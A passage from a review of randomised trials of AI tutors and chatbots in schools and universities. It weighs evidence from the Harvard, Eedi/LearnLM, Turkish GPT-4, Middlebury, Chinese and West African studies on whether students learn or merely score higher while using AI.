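The design also partly answers Richard Clark's objection that new media usually arrive with better lessons. The tutor and the class used the same content, activities and teaching principles. Lawson and colleagues could rarely confirm such a match in studies of ChatGPT. Some differences remained at Harvard, and Clark would call them differences of teaching method. A student at home could go at their own pace and get a reply to their own answer, while an instructor has to speak to a whole room.

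The main question the trial leaves open is whether its results would hold over time. Each student had only one lesson with the tutor, so nobody knows whether they would have worked as hard in the tenth. KQED also questioned whether students' interest would last, and Kestin was planning a semester-long test. The students also took the final test while the lesson was fresh. In Leite and colleagues' review of older tutoring systems, the advantage was much smaller at the end of the school year than straight after the programme. The Harvard team could have checked for the same fading with a later examination on both topics, since each half of the class had learned a different one from the tutor, but it reported only the immediate tests.

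The Harvard study was an efficacy trial run under very favourable conditions. The students had done well at school, were used to studying alone, and wanted to pass the course that included the session. A fourteen-year-old who dislikes mathematics may not spend 49 minutes answering a chatbot's questions. Experienced instructors also wrote the solutions and the instructions for the tutor's two lessons, and a university that simply gives students a chatbot does not get any of that work.

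The team suggested using the tutor to introduce students to difficult material, so that instructors could spend class time on projects and harder problems.

*AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) discusses a later randomised trial in which an AI tutor was part of a whole course. The trial involved 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large American public university. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and students' activity on the course website by 0.90 SD. The researchers suspect that the tutor replaced work students would otherwise have done.

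This does not contradict the Harvard result, because the Harvard students used the tutor for a set lesson that replaced one class. At the public university, the tutor was available alongside everything else for the whole course, and students could use it to avoid the rest. Less activity on a course website is not harmful in itself, since a student who gets a good explanation from the tutor has less reason to look for one there, but this does not readily explain why grades fell.

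### A chat that starts with a wrong answer

The English trial used the AI in ordinary mathematics lessons. Eedi, a London company, runs a website of multiple-choice questions that schools use in class. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones, each of which points to a particular misunderstanding. For example, a student who thinks 0.35 is larger than 0.4 may believe that longer decimals are always larger. When a student gets a question wrong, Eedi normally shows a hint written in advance for that mistake.

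In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025) tested whether a conversation would work better. LearnLM was a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model with extra training for teaching. The trial ran for seven weeks with 165 students aged 13 to 15, whose classes already used Eedi for an hour a week.

The team randomly assigned 91 students to hints and 74 to tutoring. When a student in the tutoring group answered the opening question on a topic incorrectly, a text chat opened. For each session, the website chose at random whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them for a human tutor to check. The same students therefore had both kinds of tutor, which makes the comparison between AI and human tutors quite strong for such a small trial. The comparison with hints is weaker because it depends on two separate groups of students.

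The 17 tutors were qualified teachers. They read every message LearnLM drafted and could send it, edit it or write their own, but they had to be satisfied enough with a message to send it as theirs. The screen looked the same in both kinds of session. Students knew from the consent process that their tutors might use AI, but LearnLM was instructed not to reveal that it was a bot. Hiding the AI this way removes most of the novelty effect, but it also means the trial cannot show how teenagers respond when they know they are talking to a machine.

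The table gives the share of students who answered correctly at three points, after adjustment for their earlier performance.

| After a mistake | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, checked by a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65% | 91% | 93% |
| Any later question on the topic | 87% | 95% | 95% |
| First question on the next topic | 56% | 61% | 66% |

The top row is weak evidence of learning. Students had just had a tutor's help with the same question, and a student who ruled out their first answer and guessed would be right a third of the time. The bottom row is more useful because students answered without help, on a topic that built on the previous one. Students who had needed no help with the previous topic got it right 69 per cent of the time, so the AI sessions brought struggling students most of the way to that level.

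The AI's lead over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of −1.4 to 12.4. The LearnLM team reasonably estimated a chance of about 94 per cent that the AI was better, but the data are also compatible with no difference. The AI's lead over hints was about 10 points, with a range of 5 to 15, and is much less likely to be due to chance.

Even so, the comparison with hints has a flaw. The team counted students who cancelled their chat before it began as having received a hint. This does not distort the comparison between the two kinds of tutor, because students could not tell which one they were about to get. But if the students who cancelled were less interested or in a hurry, they would lower the hint group's score and make tutoring look more effective than it was. The team did not report how many students cancelled. It also did not report a comparison of everyone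 assigned to tutoring with everyone assigned to hints, which would have avoided the problem.

The test also came very soon after the help, because the analysis included only students who started the next topic on the same day. The team acknowledged this and wrote that a study of lasting gains would need to keep each student with one kind of help for several months and use an outside examination.

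### What the tutors changed

Over the seven weeks, LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 74.4 per cent of them unchanged, or 76.4 per cent counting those with only a character or two changed, usually to remove an emoji. After the trial, the team categorised the reasons for the 926 edits.

The most common reason for tutors' edits, at 44 per cent, was pace. LearnLM had been instructed to ask questions and never give the answer, and it kept asking after students had understood. One tutor described a typical reply to yet another question: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" About 34 per cent of the edits made a message clearer or corrected LearnLM's understanding of the situation, and about 20 per cent changed the tone. Tutors thought the emojis looked fake, and they missed being able to greet a student they had helped before, since LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions.

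Tutors stepped in because of pace in about one in nine of all LearnLM's draft messages, and because of clarity in about one in twelve. Without supervision, a student would have met one of these problems every few messages.

The safety check found five factual errors and no harmful content. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3, and another included a Chinese word for triangles. The other three got details of the conversation wrong, such as which answer the student had chosen. Tutors caught all five before students saw them.

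Five errors in 3,617 messages is a very low rate, but it may be an undercount. The tutors reviewed only the messages they had edited or rewritten, so they would have missed mistakes in any message that a hurried tutor had approved unchanged. They found no harmful messages, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,200, which would matter in a service with many thousands of users. The messages came from conversations with real teenagers, which makes them better evidence than tests on simulated students.

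Models have improved a great deal since Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes, but factual mistakes were already rare. The more common problem was detecting when a bored thirteen-year-old had had enough, and a model that is better at mathematics will not necessarily be better at that.

The Eedi trial tested an AI with an experienced teacher reading every message, on questions where Eedi had already worked out what the student probably misunderstood. It did not test whether AI "can function as a reliable instructional tool on its own", as a summary in Stanford University's SCALE initiative's *Research Notes* concluded. The chat also started automatically when a student made a mistake. It is harder for tutors to help when they wait for a question, and in Oreopoulos and Low's study of Khanmigo in Tennessee, the median student messaged it on only a third of practice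 days.

The trial does support LearnLM as a way for human tutors to spend less time on each student. Surveyed afterwards, 14 of the 17 tutors chose help with several students at once as its most useful feature. The team could not measure how much time the tutors saved, because they moved between the two kinds of session within the same lesson.

### The 2026 trial and the standardised test

In November 2025 Eedi announced the result with the headline that AI tutoring with a human in the loop outperforms human-only support. By the following April it was more careful, describing the earlier findings as "signposts, not conclusions" in *Launched*, its announcement of a larger trial with Google DeepMind.

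The new trial followed most of the advice in the earlier paper. Each student kept the same kind of help throughout. The main outcome was Star Maths, a standardised test from another company, Renaissance. Eedi Labs named that outcome in a public trial register before the tutoring began, in the entry *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), so the company could not later switch to a more flattering one unnoticed.

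The trial had four groups. After a wrong answer, students in one group got Eedi's usual videos and practice questions, and students in another chatted with a human tutor. The other two groups chatted with an AI tutor whose messages a human checked. In one of these, the AI also received information about the student's past mistakes and progress.

Eedi announced a 12-week trial with 1,525 students in ten schools. But the results cover 1,179 students over ten weeks, from April to July, with one lesson of 30 to 35 minutes a week, according to *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026), a report by the American education news site The 74.

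On questions similar to the one they had got wrong, students with an AI or human tutor were right 56 to 58 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for those with videos and practice. On Star Maths, which 916 students took before and after the trial, tutoring made no difference. Students with an AI tutor scored about the same as those with videos and practice, and students with a human tutor scored slightly lower than either. Giving the AI extra information about each student did not help. Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, thinks this is because the AI already had information about the misunderstanding behind each wrong answer.

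The AI's lead over human tutors disappeared in the larger trial. The news site The 74 compares the new figures with the 66 and 61 per cent reported in 2025, but the 2025 figures came from the first question on the next topic, while the new ones come from a similar question on the same topic. The trial register lists the next-topic question as a separate outcome. Even on identical measures, a smaller lead would not be surprising, because the earlier estimate of 5.5 points was so uncertain.

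The flat Star Maths result has several possible causes, all familiar from older software. The test covers the whole subject, while each chat dealt with one misunderstanding. Ten weekly lessons come to five or six hours. If students learned as much from an hour on Eedi as from an hour on Mindspark in Rajasthan, the whole trial would have added about 0.04 SD, and the comparison students, who spent the same lessons on Eedi, would have gained most of that too. Tutoring also takes time, so the tutored students probably covered fewer topics in more depth. This is likely why those with human tutors did slightly worse.

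The comparison was also tougher than in 2025, because students in the comparison group got practice questions and videos after a mistake instead of a written hint.

The trial was too small to detect an effect of 0.04 SD. If the 916 students were spread across the groups as planned, and if the earlier Star Maths score explained half the variation in the later one, as Eedi assumed, the margin of error for AI tutoring compared with videos and practice would be about 0.12 SD either way. The trial could therefore have missed a gain of 0.10 SD, Kraft's median, but would probably have detected one of 0.20 SD.

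Girls with either kind of tutor tended to do slightly better on Star Maths, while boys may have done slightly worse. Eedi did not list a comparison by sex in the public part of the register. Fewer than a thousand students were split into four groups and then by sex, so a pattern like this can easily arise by chance. It should be tested in another trial before a school acts on it.

Matching a human tutor in a text chat may also be easier than it sounds, because the human tutors typed their replies and could not see the student's face or working. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* describes a study in which AI teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

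Eedi deserves credit for publishing a disappointing result for its own product in some detail, which few of the companies in the earlier cases did.

### Eedi's two-year trial of its website

Eedi also reports a much larger effect, 0.30 SD on a standardised mathematics test, for pupils who used its website for two years, from age 11 to 13. That trial did not include the AI tutor. Eedi commissioned it, and WhatWorked Education, a British research organisation that has worked with the company since 2022, analysed the results.

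An effect of 0.30 SD on a broad test, compared with schools that mostly already had another mathematics website, would be one of the best results for any teaching software. The effect grew from 0.17 SD after one year to 0.46 after 18 months, then fell to 0.30. The initial growth may mean that teachers needed time to learn to use the website well.

Most schools, however, dropped out of the trial. It started with about 3,450 pupils in 20 schools and ended with 1,192 pupils in nine. Eedi also says that, counting from the original random assignment, 81 per cent of the comparison schools and 62.5 per cent of the Eedi schools dropped out. Those percentages fit an original 32 schools, 16 in each group, with three comparison schools and six Eedi schools remaining. A separate analysis found that the remaining groups had been similar at the start of the trial. But with only three comparison schools,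 a single good or bad mathematics department can change the result a lot, even when starting scores are balanced.

Eedi also reports that pupils who answered more questions gained more, with an effect of 0.48 SD for those who completed at least 240 questions and 0.84 SD for those who completed at least 400. These figures mostly follow from the method, which attributes the whole gain to pupils who reached the threshold and assumes that the rest gained nothing. About 60 per cent of pupils completed 240 questions, and dividing the overall effect of 0.30 SD by 0.60 gives 0.50. About 39 per cent completed 400, and dividing 0.30 by 0.39 gives 0.77. Raising the threshold would increase the estimate even if every pupil had gained the same amount.

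Eedi also ran a one-year trial in schools that did not already use a mathematics website. The effect was 0.10 SD, with a range from −0.04 to 0.24. Eedi attributes this result to how schools used the website, since two-thirds of teachers set it only as homework and many were already sceptical of digital tools. That is probably right, but sceptical teachers who set software as homework are common in ordinary schools, so the lower figure may be a better forecast for a district that buys the website for everyone.

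### Taking the human out

Groot told The 74 that having expert tutors check the AI is expensive and "not a scalable solution". In September 2026 Eedi began a trial with more than 15,000 students in which the AI writes to them directly and a human steps in only if a conversation goes wrong. Tutors used to change a quarter of the AI's messages. Students will now receive such messages unedited, unless a newer model or better instructions have improved them.

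*Bridging the Gap*, from J-PAL, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that specialises in randomised trials, describes a study of Eedi in British state schools over the same school year. The plan is for about 236 classes and 5,900 students, with Star Maths as the main outcome and particular attention to pupils from poor families. Teachers in the Eedi classes also get regular emails with advice based on their pupils' answers. A full year is long enough for a fair test of the tutor. But the comparison classes will carry on as usual, so any gain in the Eedi classes could come from the questions, the emails or the AI, and the trial cannot separate their effects.

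## GPT-4 in Turkish high schools: scores with the tool and scores without it

The Harvard and Eedi tutors both held back answers so that students would have to think, whereas an ordinary chatbot gives the answer to anyone who asks. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) compared the two designs in mathematics lessons at a large Turkish high school. Students using either version did much better on practice problems than students without AI. On an exam without laptops, compared with students who never had AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse, and those who had used the version that held back answers did no better.

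### The same problems, practised three ways

The trial ran in the autumn term of 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, in grades nine to eleven (roughly ages 14 to 17). The school places students in classes at random, apart from its honours classes, which the main analysis left out. The team then assigned each class to one of three groups.

The comparison classes practised with their textbooks and notes. A second group had laptops with a plain version of GPT-4 in a chat window, much like ChatGPT. GPT-4's instructions contained the problem and told it to help the student and do what the student asked. The third group had the same chat window, but with much longer instructions that included the correct solution to each problem, common student mistakes and advice on how to respond to them, all written by teachers. These instructions told GPT-4 to use this material to give small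 hints and never the full solution, much as Khanmigo does.

Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic the class had already studied. Students then worked through practice problems, with or without GPT-4, and took a closed-book exam on their own. Each exam problem was very similar to a practice problem. The practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades, and graders from outside the school marked the papers.

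| Group | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28 | 32 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 42 | 27 |
| GPT-4 with teacher-written hints | 65 | 32 |

Each AI group's score is the comparison group's average plus the estimated effect of the tool that group used. Relative to the comparison group, the plain version raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the hint version raised them by 127 per cent. On the exam, the plain version lowered scores by 17 per cent.

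The widely quoted 17 per cent loss is about five points on a hard exam, or 0.19 SD, with an uncertainty range of about one to ten points. The team had also registered a simpler comparison of group averages in advance, which gives a loss of 3.5 points, or 11 per cent, in the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

The null result for the hint version is more precise. It ranges from a loss of about 0.11 SD to a gain of about 0.08 SD, which rules out even a gain the size of Kraft's median. Teaching tools also usually do best on exams like this one, which students took minutes after practising and in which every problem closely resembled one they had just done. If the hints had taught students much, their scores should have been higher.

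Students with plain GPT-4 did not think they had learned less than the comparison group, and those with the hint version overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

### Copying the answer

Plain GPT-4 could have lowered exam scores by teaching students wrong mathematics. When the team asked it to solve each practice problem ten times, only 51 per cent of its answers were correct. Most of the wrong answers came from a wrong method, and some only from arithmetic errors.

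Bastani and colleagues used GPT-4's mistakes to test whether students were studying its solutions or copying them. Students who had learned wrong methods from GPT-4 should have done worse on the exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong. Wrong methods lowered practice scores, but the team found no sign that they lowered scores on the matching exam problems. Arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much as wrong methods did, even though students knew arithmetic well and should have been able to catch them. Both findings suggest that students were copying answers without working through them.

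In every session, the two most common ways students opened a conversation with plain GPT-4 were pasting in the question and asking for the answer, which together made up 49 to 68 per cent of first messages. Students with the hint version gradually changed how they used it, and by the fourth session they most often opened with an attempt at the answer.

A student who copies the tool's answer gets marks for the practice problem without practising. Better models will not fix this, because GPT-4's errors did not cause the harm. Today's models rarely get school mathematics wrong, so copying now earns higher marks than it did in 2023 and is more tempting.

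The hint version prevented the copying, but its users still learned no more than students with a textbook. One likely reason is that its hints could include the next step and it showed students whether their answers were right, so they could reach a correct solution one hint at a time without being able to find the steps alone. That would explain how practice scores more than doubled while exam scores stayed the same.

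### Programmers in Munich, Sydney and at Anthropic

A trial at the Technical University of Munich found a similar gap among students on an introductory programming course. The developers of Iris, the university's AI tutor, which gives hints, randomly assigned students to Iris, ChatGPT or no AI for a 90-minute exercise, then gave everyone a knowledge test. According to the developers' *Study Results*, the average exercise score was 72 per cent with ChatGPT, 58 per cent with Iris and 30 per cent without AI. All three groups improved by similar amounts on the knowledge test.

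This trial began with 452 students, but the developers analysed only 275 after removing others for poor-quality data, which could have biased the comparison. With about 90 students in each group, the margin of error on the knowledge test was up to 0.3 standard deviations either way, so the trial could have missed a useful gain or a loss like the one in Turkey.

The university's summary, *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education*, argues that the hint-based tutor, Iris, balances help and challenge well. Students with Iris reported more motivation than those without AI, but they learned no more than students with ChatGPT. Students also found ChatGPT easier to use and more helpful than Iris.

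Two smaller experiments with programmers found lower test scores among those who used AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 55 students in Sydney three short tasks in the language C, with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89 per cent on the code, against 69 per cent for the search group, but 41 per cent against 53 on a recall test straight afterwards and 39 against 52 two days later. Shen and Tamkin, of Anthropic, asked developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. According to The Decoder's article *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why*, those with AI scored about 50 per cent on a later quiz, against 65 per cent for those without. People who handed the whole task to the AI finished fastest and scored 39 per cent.

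How much students learn seems to depend a good deal on what they ask for. *Training to Code with Generative AI* (2024) combined field data with two laboratory experiments and found that students learned more when they asked a chatbot for explanations and less when they asked for solutions. When students could copy and paste, they asked for solutions more often and learned less as a result.

### Essays at Middlebury College

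An ordinary chatbot can also help students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, recruited 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont and gave them up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. A random half could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT already open. The others could use the web but not AI. Everyone then took a short test without help. A week later they came back for a longer test and a second essay, both unannounced and again without help.

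Students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on the first test and 0.21 SD higher a week later. These figures include everyone assigned to that group, about a third of whom never used the ChatGPT account. The later gain is uncertain (p ≈ 0.07). The first test had only five questions, and students allowed to use AI were more likely to break the rules during it. Excluding everyone who admitted breaking them reduces the effect to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the gain a week later is better evidence of learning, though it is less precise.

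Essays written with AI were 0.34 SD better, and unaided essays a week later were 0.24 SD better, though the second gain could be due to chance. These results need some caution because the July 2026 version of the paper reported little change in essay quality, and the gains appear in the October version.

Contractor and Reyes read the ChatGPT logs and sorted the AI users by what they asked for. About 61 per cent used ChatGPT to explain things and otherwise did their own work, 27 per cent mixed explanation with having it write for them, and 9 per cent only had it write for them. Students in the last group handed in essays 1.50 SD better than the comparison group's, but a week later their unaided essays were slightly worse. Their test scores went from 0.29 SD above the comparison group to 0.24 SD below it. Those who used ChatGPT only for explanations were still 0.24 SD ahead.

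This fits the Turkish result, but it rests on about six students (nine per cent of the AI users), who chose for themselves how to use the tool. Students who have ChatGPT write their essays may also care less about the topic. The trial gives good evidence that access to ChatGPT helped this group on average, but much weaker evidence that having it write the essay eliminated the benefit.

### Homework in a Chinese county

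The largest losses appear in a study without random assignment. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary students in one county in central China for up to 30 months. In June 2025 the students reported the month they had first used generative AI. The researchers compared each user's scores before and after that month with the scores of students who never used it, over the same period.

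After six months, AI users' homework scores were 18 per cent higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64. Their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20 per cent lower. Those who had used AI for two years or more scored 24 per cent lower on the high-school entrance exam and 18 per cent lower on the college entrance exam.

The losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework fastest. After more than five months of use, 81 per cent of users were completing assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than even the fastest students without AI. These users got high homework marks and very low exam marks. Users who took 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time. These slower users had not been stronger students beforehand, and their homework marks were higher than those of non-users, which suggests that they did use AI.

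The 20 per cent loss amounts to 1.4 SD, which the World Bank called extraordinarily large in *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*. It is hard to accept at face value. Averaging each student's marks over seven to nine subjects narrows the spread between students, which inflates the loss when it is measured in SDs, but the loss in mathematics alone was still 0.84 SD. That is about twice what a ten-year-old learns in a year on Kraft's figures. The researchers estimate that quicker homework cut total study time by only 5 or 6 per cent, so a loss this large would mean that students were also taking shortcuts elsewhere, or that homework matters far more than other study.

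Some of the loss could have another cause, since students who lose interest in school may take up AI then to get homework over with. However, users and non-users had almost identical scores before adoption, and drops this large were very rare among students without AI, even in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone used it. Users who reported more hours also lost more. The direction of the effect is therefore believable, but its size needs confirming in a study that does not rely on students' memory of when they started using AI. The link with homework speed is weaker still, because fast finishers may differ from slow ones in other ways, as Strömberg and colleagues acknowledge.

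### Why the results differ

| Study | Study time | Effect on work done with AI (SD) | Effect on unassisted test (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, plain GPT-4 | Fixed class session | 0.48 | −0.19 |
| Turkey, hint version | Fixed class session | 1.26 | −0.01 |
| Munich, ChatGPT | 90-minute exercise | 1.10 | No significant difference |
| Munich, Iris | 90-minute exercise | 0.76 | No significant difference |
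| Middlebury, ChatGPT | Up to 35 minutes, supervised | 0.34 | 0.28, then 0.21 a week later |
| China, students' own tools | Homework at their own pace | 1.9 | −1.4 |

In every row, students did better work with AI, by between a third of a standard deviation and nearly two. The size of that gain did not predict how much they learned. Middlebury students had the smallest gain with the tool, but they were the only group with a clear gain when they worked without it.

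Time explains part of the difference. At Middlebury, students with and without AI spent the same time on the task, mostly the full 35 minutes. Those without AI gained 1.02 SD and AI added 0.28 SD, so students with AI learned about 27 per cent more per minute. Chinese students with AI spent about 30 per cent less time on homework. If learning is proportional to time, a student who learned 27 per cent faster but spent 30 per cent less time would learn about a tenth less than a student without AI (1.27 × 0.70 = 0.89). The same chatbot, with the same explanations, could then help in a laboratory and do harm at home. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from very different students and tasks.

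Time cannot fully explain the results, since the Turkish sessions had a fixed length and students still learned less. Middlebury students were learning a new topic, so a good explanation was a large part of what they needed, whereas Turkish students were practising methods their teachers had already explained. A chatbot that did the exercise for them took away most of the value of the session.

Supervision also differed. In Turkey, a teacher and an assistant kept students off other websites, but the rules allowed copying from GPT-4. At Middlebury, two supervisors watched each room. They did not forbid students to have the essay written for them, but being watched may have discouraged it. The Chinese students worked at home without supervision.

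Incentives probably mattered too, though their role is less clear. In Turkey the practice problems counted towards grades, so students could gain by copying. Middlebury students could also gain by copying, since they earned lottery tickets for a good essay as well as for correct test answers, yet few of them only copied. They had volunteered for what the recruiters called a study on learning, and their average college grade was close to an A, so they may simply have wanted to understand the topic.

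The best evidence on how students use a tool comes from experiments that randomly steer them towards one use or another. Contractor and Reyes found six in which all students had the same AI and some also got a tutoring prompt, guided steps, written advice or a note-taking task. Steering raised later unassisted scores in four of the six. The Turkish trial was one of the four, with the hint group scoring 0.18 SD higher than the plain GPT-4 group. The Munich trial was one of the two exceptions. Guidance can protect students from the harm a chatbot does, but, as in the Turkish trial, it may only bring them back to where they would have been without AI.

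The harm in Turkey is also atypical of experiments with AI. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other randomised studies that gave students AI for a learning task and then tested them without it. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 SD (range 0.08 to 0.29). Most of these studies tested specially built tools over short periods, so the average may be a poor guide to how an ordinary chatbot affects students who use it for homework.

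### What a good score can hide

A trial that reports only scores achieved with the tool therefore gives no evidence of learning. A company selling something like the Turkish hint version could truthfully report that students got far more exercises right while using it, but a school couldn't tell from that how they would do on the summer exams. Homework marks can mislead teachers in the same way. Among the Chinese users with above-average homework marks, those with the highest homework marks tended to have the lowest exam marks.

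An unassisted test is necessary, but it is not enough if the students studied under supervision and the school plans to let them use the tool at home. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect the difference between supervised and unsupervised use in ten years of records from ALEKS, the mathematics program that had almost no effect in Leite and colleagues' review. A student can easily paste a word problem into a chatbot, but many ALEKS graph problems require the student to read a plot and move objects on the screen. If students were using chatbots, they should have begun finishing word problems faster, while their times on graph problems stayed the same.

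In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out, the time students spent on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 27 per cent in college, 31 per cent in high school and 9 per cent in middle school. It did not change detectably among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who have less freedom to use chatbots.

Many American colleges also use an ALEKS test to place new students in mathematics courses, and only some of them supervise it. After ChatGPT's release, students sped up on word problems only on unsupervised tests. On supervised tests, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems, with a range from 2 to 44 per cent. For a problem that 60 per cent of students used to get right, that would mean about 53 per cent. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 per cent.

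FutureEd, an education think tank, points out that the researchers could not see whether students were using AI. Still, AI use seems the most likely explanation for students getting faster at word problems only when unsupervised. The effect on knowledge is less certain because it is based on about 6,700 answers and is barely statistically significant.

Most of the trials described so far took place in lessons, computer rooms or laboratories, where an adult was present and students had little else to do. Their results are a fair guide for schools that plan to use a tutor in the same way. To judge a tutor for homework, a school needs a trial in which students used it at home, where they could also open an ordinary chatbot, and then took a supervised test without either.

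## AI in teacher-led lessons in Sierra Leone, Ghana and Nigeria

Three trials in West Africa between 2023 and 2025 put AI tutors into supervised school sessions. In all three, students with the tutor scored higher than comparison students on a test taken without AI, with effects of 0.24 to 0.36 SD. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a median effect of 0.10 SD in education trials in low- and middle-income countries, the same as Kraft's median.

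These results came from ordinary school buildings with local teachers, shared devices, unreliable internet and, in two of the countries, power cuts. That makes them harder to dismiss than gains measured in a university laboratory.

| | Sierra Leone | Ghana | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and tool | Mathematics, Gemini | Mathematics, Rori | English, Microsoft Copilot |
| Students | Whole classes, aged 13 and over | Pupils in 11 schools of one network | Volunteers, aged about 15 |
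| Length | Eight weeks | February to August 2023 | Six weeks |
| Time offered | 12 hours, in place of lessons | An hour a week, in study periods | 18 hours, after school |
| Comparison students | Ordinary mathematics lessons | The same timetable without Rori | No extra sessions |
| Effect in the subject (SD) | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

### Sierra Leone: half of the mathematics lessons

The trial in Sierra Leone is the largest of the three and has the strongest design. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that the team randomly chose half of the 48 mathematics classes in 12 government-supported schools to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks students questions instead of giving them answers. Fab AI, an organisation that promotes technology for disadvantaged learners, led the evaluation. The Gates Foundation and Google's charitable arm, Google.org,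 supported the work.

For eight weeks in late 2025, the chosen classes used Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics periods. The teacher introduced a topic, pairs of students worked on it with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. In each pair, one student typed while the other took notes, and they swapped roles the next lesson. Teachers wrote the opening prompts themselves after a day of training. Comparison teachers had the same training, and many teachers taught both kinds of class, so differences between teachers are unlikely to explain the result.

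Students averaged about 15 hours with Gemini, and 69 per cent reached the 12 hours requested. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, compared that share with the 5 per cent typical of voluntary educational software. The comparison favours Gemini, because students in a timetabled lesson use what the teacher assigns. A monitor at each school also charged the tablets and dealt with technical faults. In Rajasthan, use of Mindspark halved when its lab assistants had to cover several schools each.

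Some classes logged more than twice the 12 hours. Scheduled mathematics lessons totalled 24 hours over the eight weeks (four 45-minute periods a week), so those classes must have used Gemini in nearly every lesson or added sessions. In most classes, though, the AI replaced ordinary teaching, so the trial did not simply compare more time on mathematics with less.

Oxford MeasurEd, an assessment company, wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini. Half of the questions covered that term's topics and half covered broader or earlier material, so the tests matched the lessons less closely than typical local tests do.

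Students in the Gemini classes finished 0.258 SD ahead (range 0.03 to 0.49). The range is wide because the team randomised 48 classes, and students in the same class tend to get similar scores. The analysis plan, Fab AI's *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, named two main estimates to interpret together. The 0.258 figure adjusts for students' scores before the trial. The other, 0.216 SD, includes everyone who took the final test, without adjustment, and is not statistically significant.

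The adjustment looks reasonable because the Gemini classes, by chance, started about 0.17 SD behind, and correcting for that accounts for most of the gap between the two estimates. But the published report gives the significant estimate in its summary and the other in an appendix table, although the plan committed the researchers to discussing any difference between them.

Google also reported an effect of 0.38 SD for students who completed 12 hours. That figure comes from the same method as Eedi's estimates for heavy users and has the same flaw.

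### Who gained in Sierra Leone

Students who were already good at mathematics gained most. The estimated gain was 0.25 SD for a student of average starting ability, about 0.45 SD for a student one SD above average, and about 0.06 SD for a student one SD below. Mindspark, which set work at each child's level, helped weak and strong pupils about equally. A likely reason for the difference is that teachers in Sierra Leone planned Gemini lessons around the topic the class had reached.

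Google and Fab AI suspect that low motivation, weak digital skills and poor reading hold weaker students back. The trial's data give little support to the reading explanation, even though Gemini teaches mostly through text and some students could barely write. Students who started with low reading scores gained about as much as better readers.

The results differed even more between the two grades. Grade-eight students with Gemini gained about 0.35 SD, while grade-seven students with Gemini ended 0.08 SD behind the comparison classes. This result also appears only in the appendix. The trial had only 16 grade-seven classes, so the small loss may not be real, but there is no sign of a gain. The grades may have differed because grade eight repeats the grade-seven topics in more depth, so the older students were practising ideas they had met before. The average figure may therefore overstate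 the benefit for a school that wants to use Gemini to introduce new topics.

The conversations looked very different from those in the Turkish trial, where students with plain GPT-4 mostly pasted in the question or asked for the answer. In Sierra Leone, only 5 per cent of messages came from conversations aimed mainly at getting a solution, and Gemini gave a direct solution in 2 per cent of its replies. These figures are approximate because a smaller Gemini model did the classifying. The team had locked the students' accounts to Guided Learning, which a student at home can switch off.

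### Ghana: a tutor on WhatsApp

Rori is a mathematics tutor that runs on WhatsApp, so it works on a cheap phone with a weak signal. It has more than 500 short lessons, each with an explanation and practice questions. A student who gets stuck sees a hint and then a worked solution. Language models let students type answers and questions in their own words, but people designed the lesson sequence in advance. This makes Rori more like older tutoring systems than Gemini is.

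Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, tested the AI maths tutor Rori in 11 Ghanaian schools run by Rising Academies, the network that created it. They randomly assigned five schools to use Rori and six to continue without it. Pupils in the Rori schools worked alone on phones for two half-hour study periods a week, with a teacher present mainly to fix technical problems.

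All the pupils took the same 35-question test in February and August 2023. On average, pupils with Rori answered 5.1 more questions correctly in August, and the others answered 2.1 more. That difference of three questions is the 0.36 SD effect. Rori costs about $5 per pupil per year, excluding the initial setup, which would be very cheap for a gain of this size.

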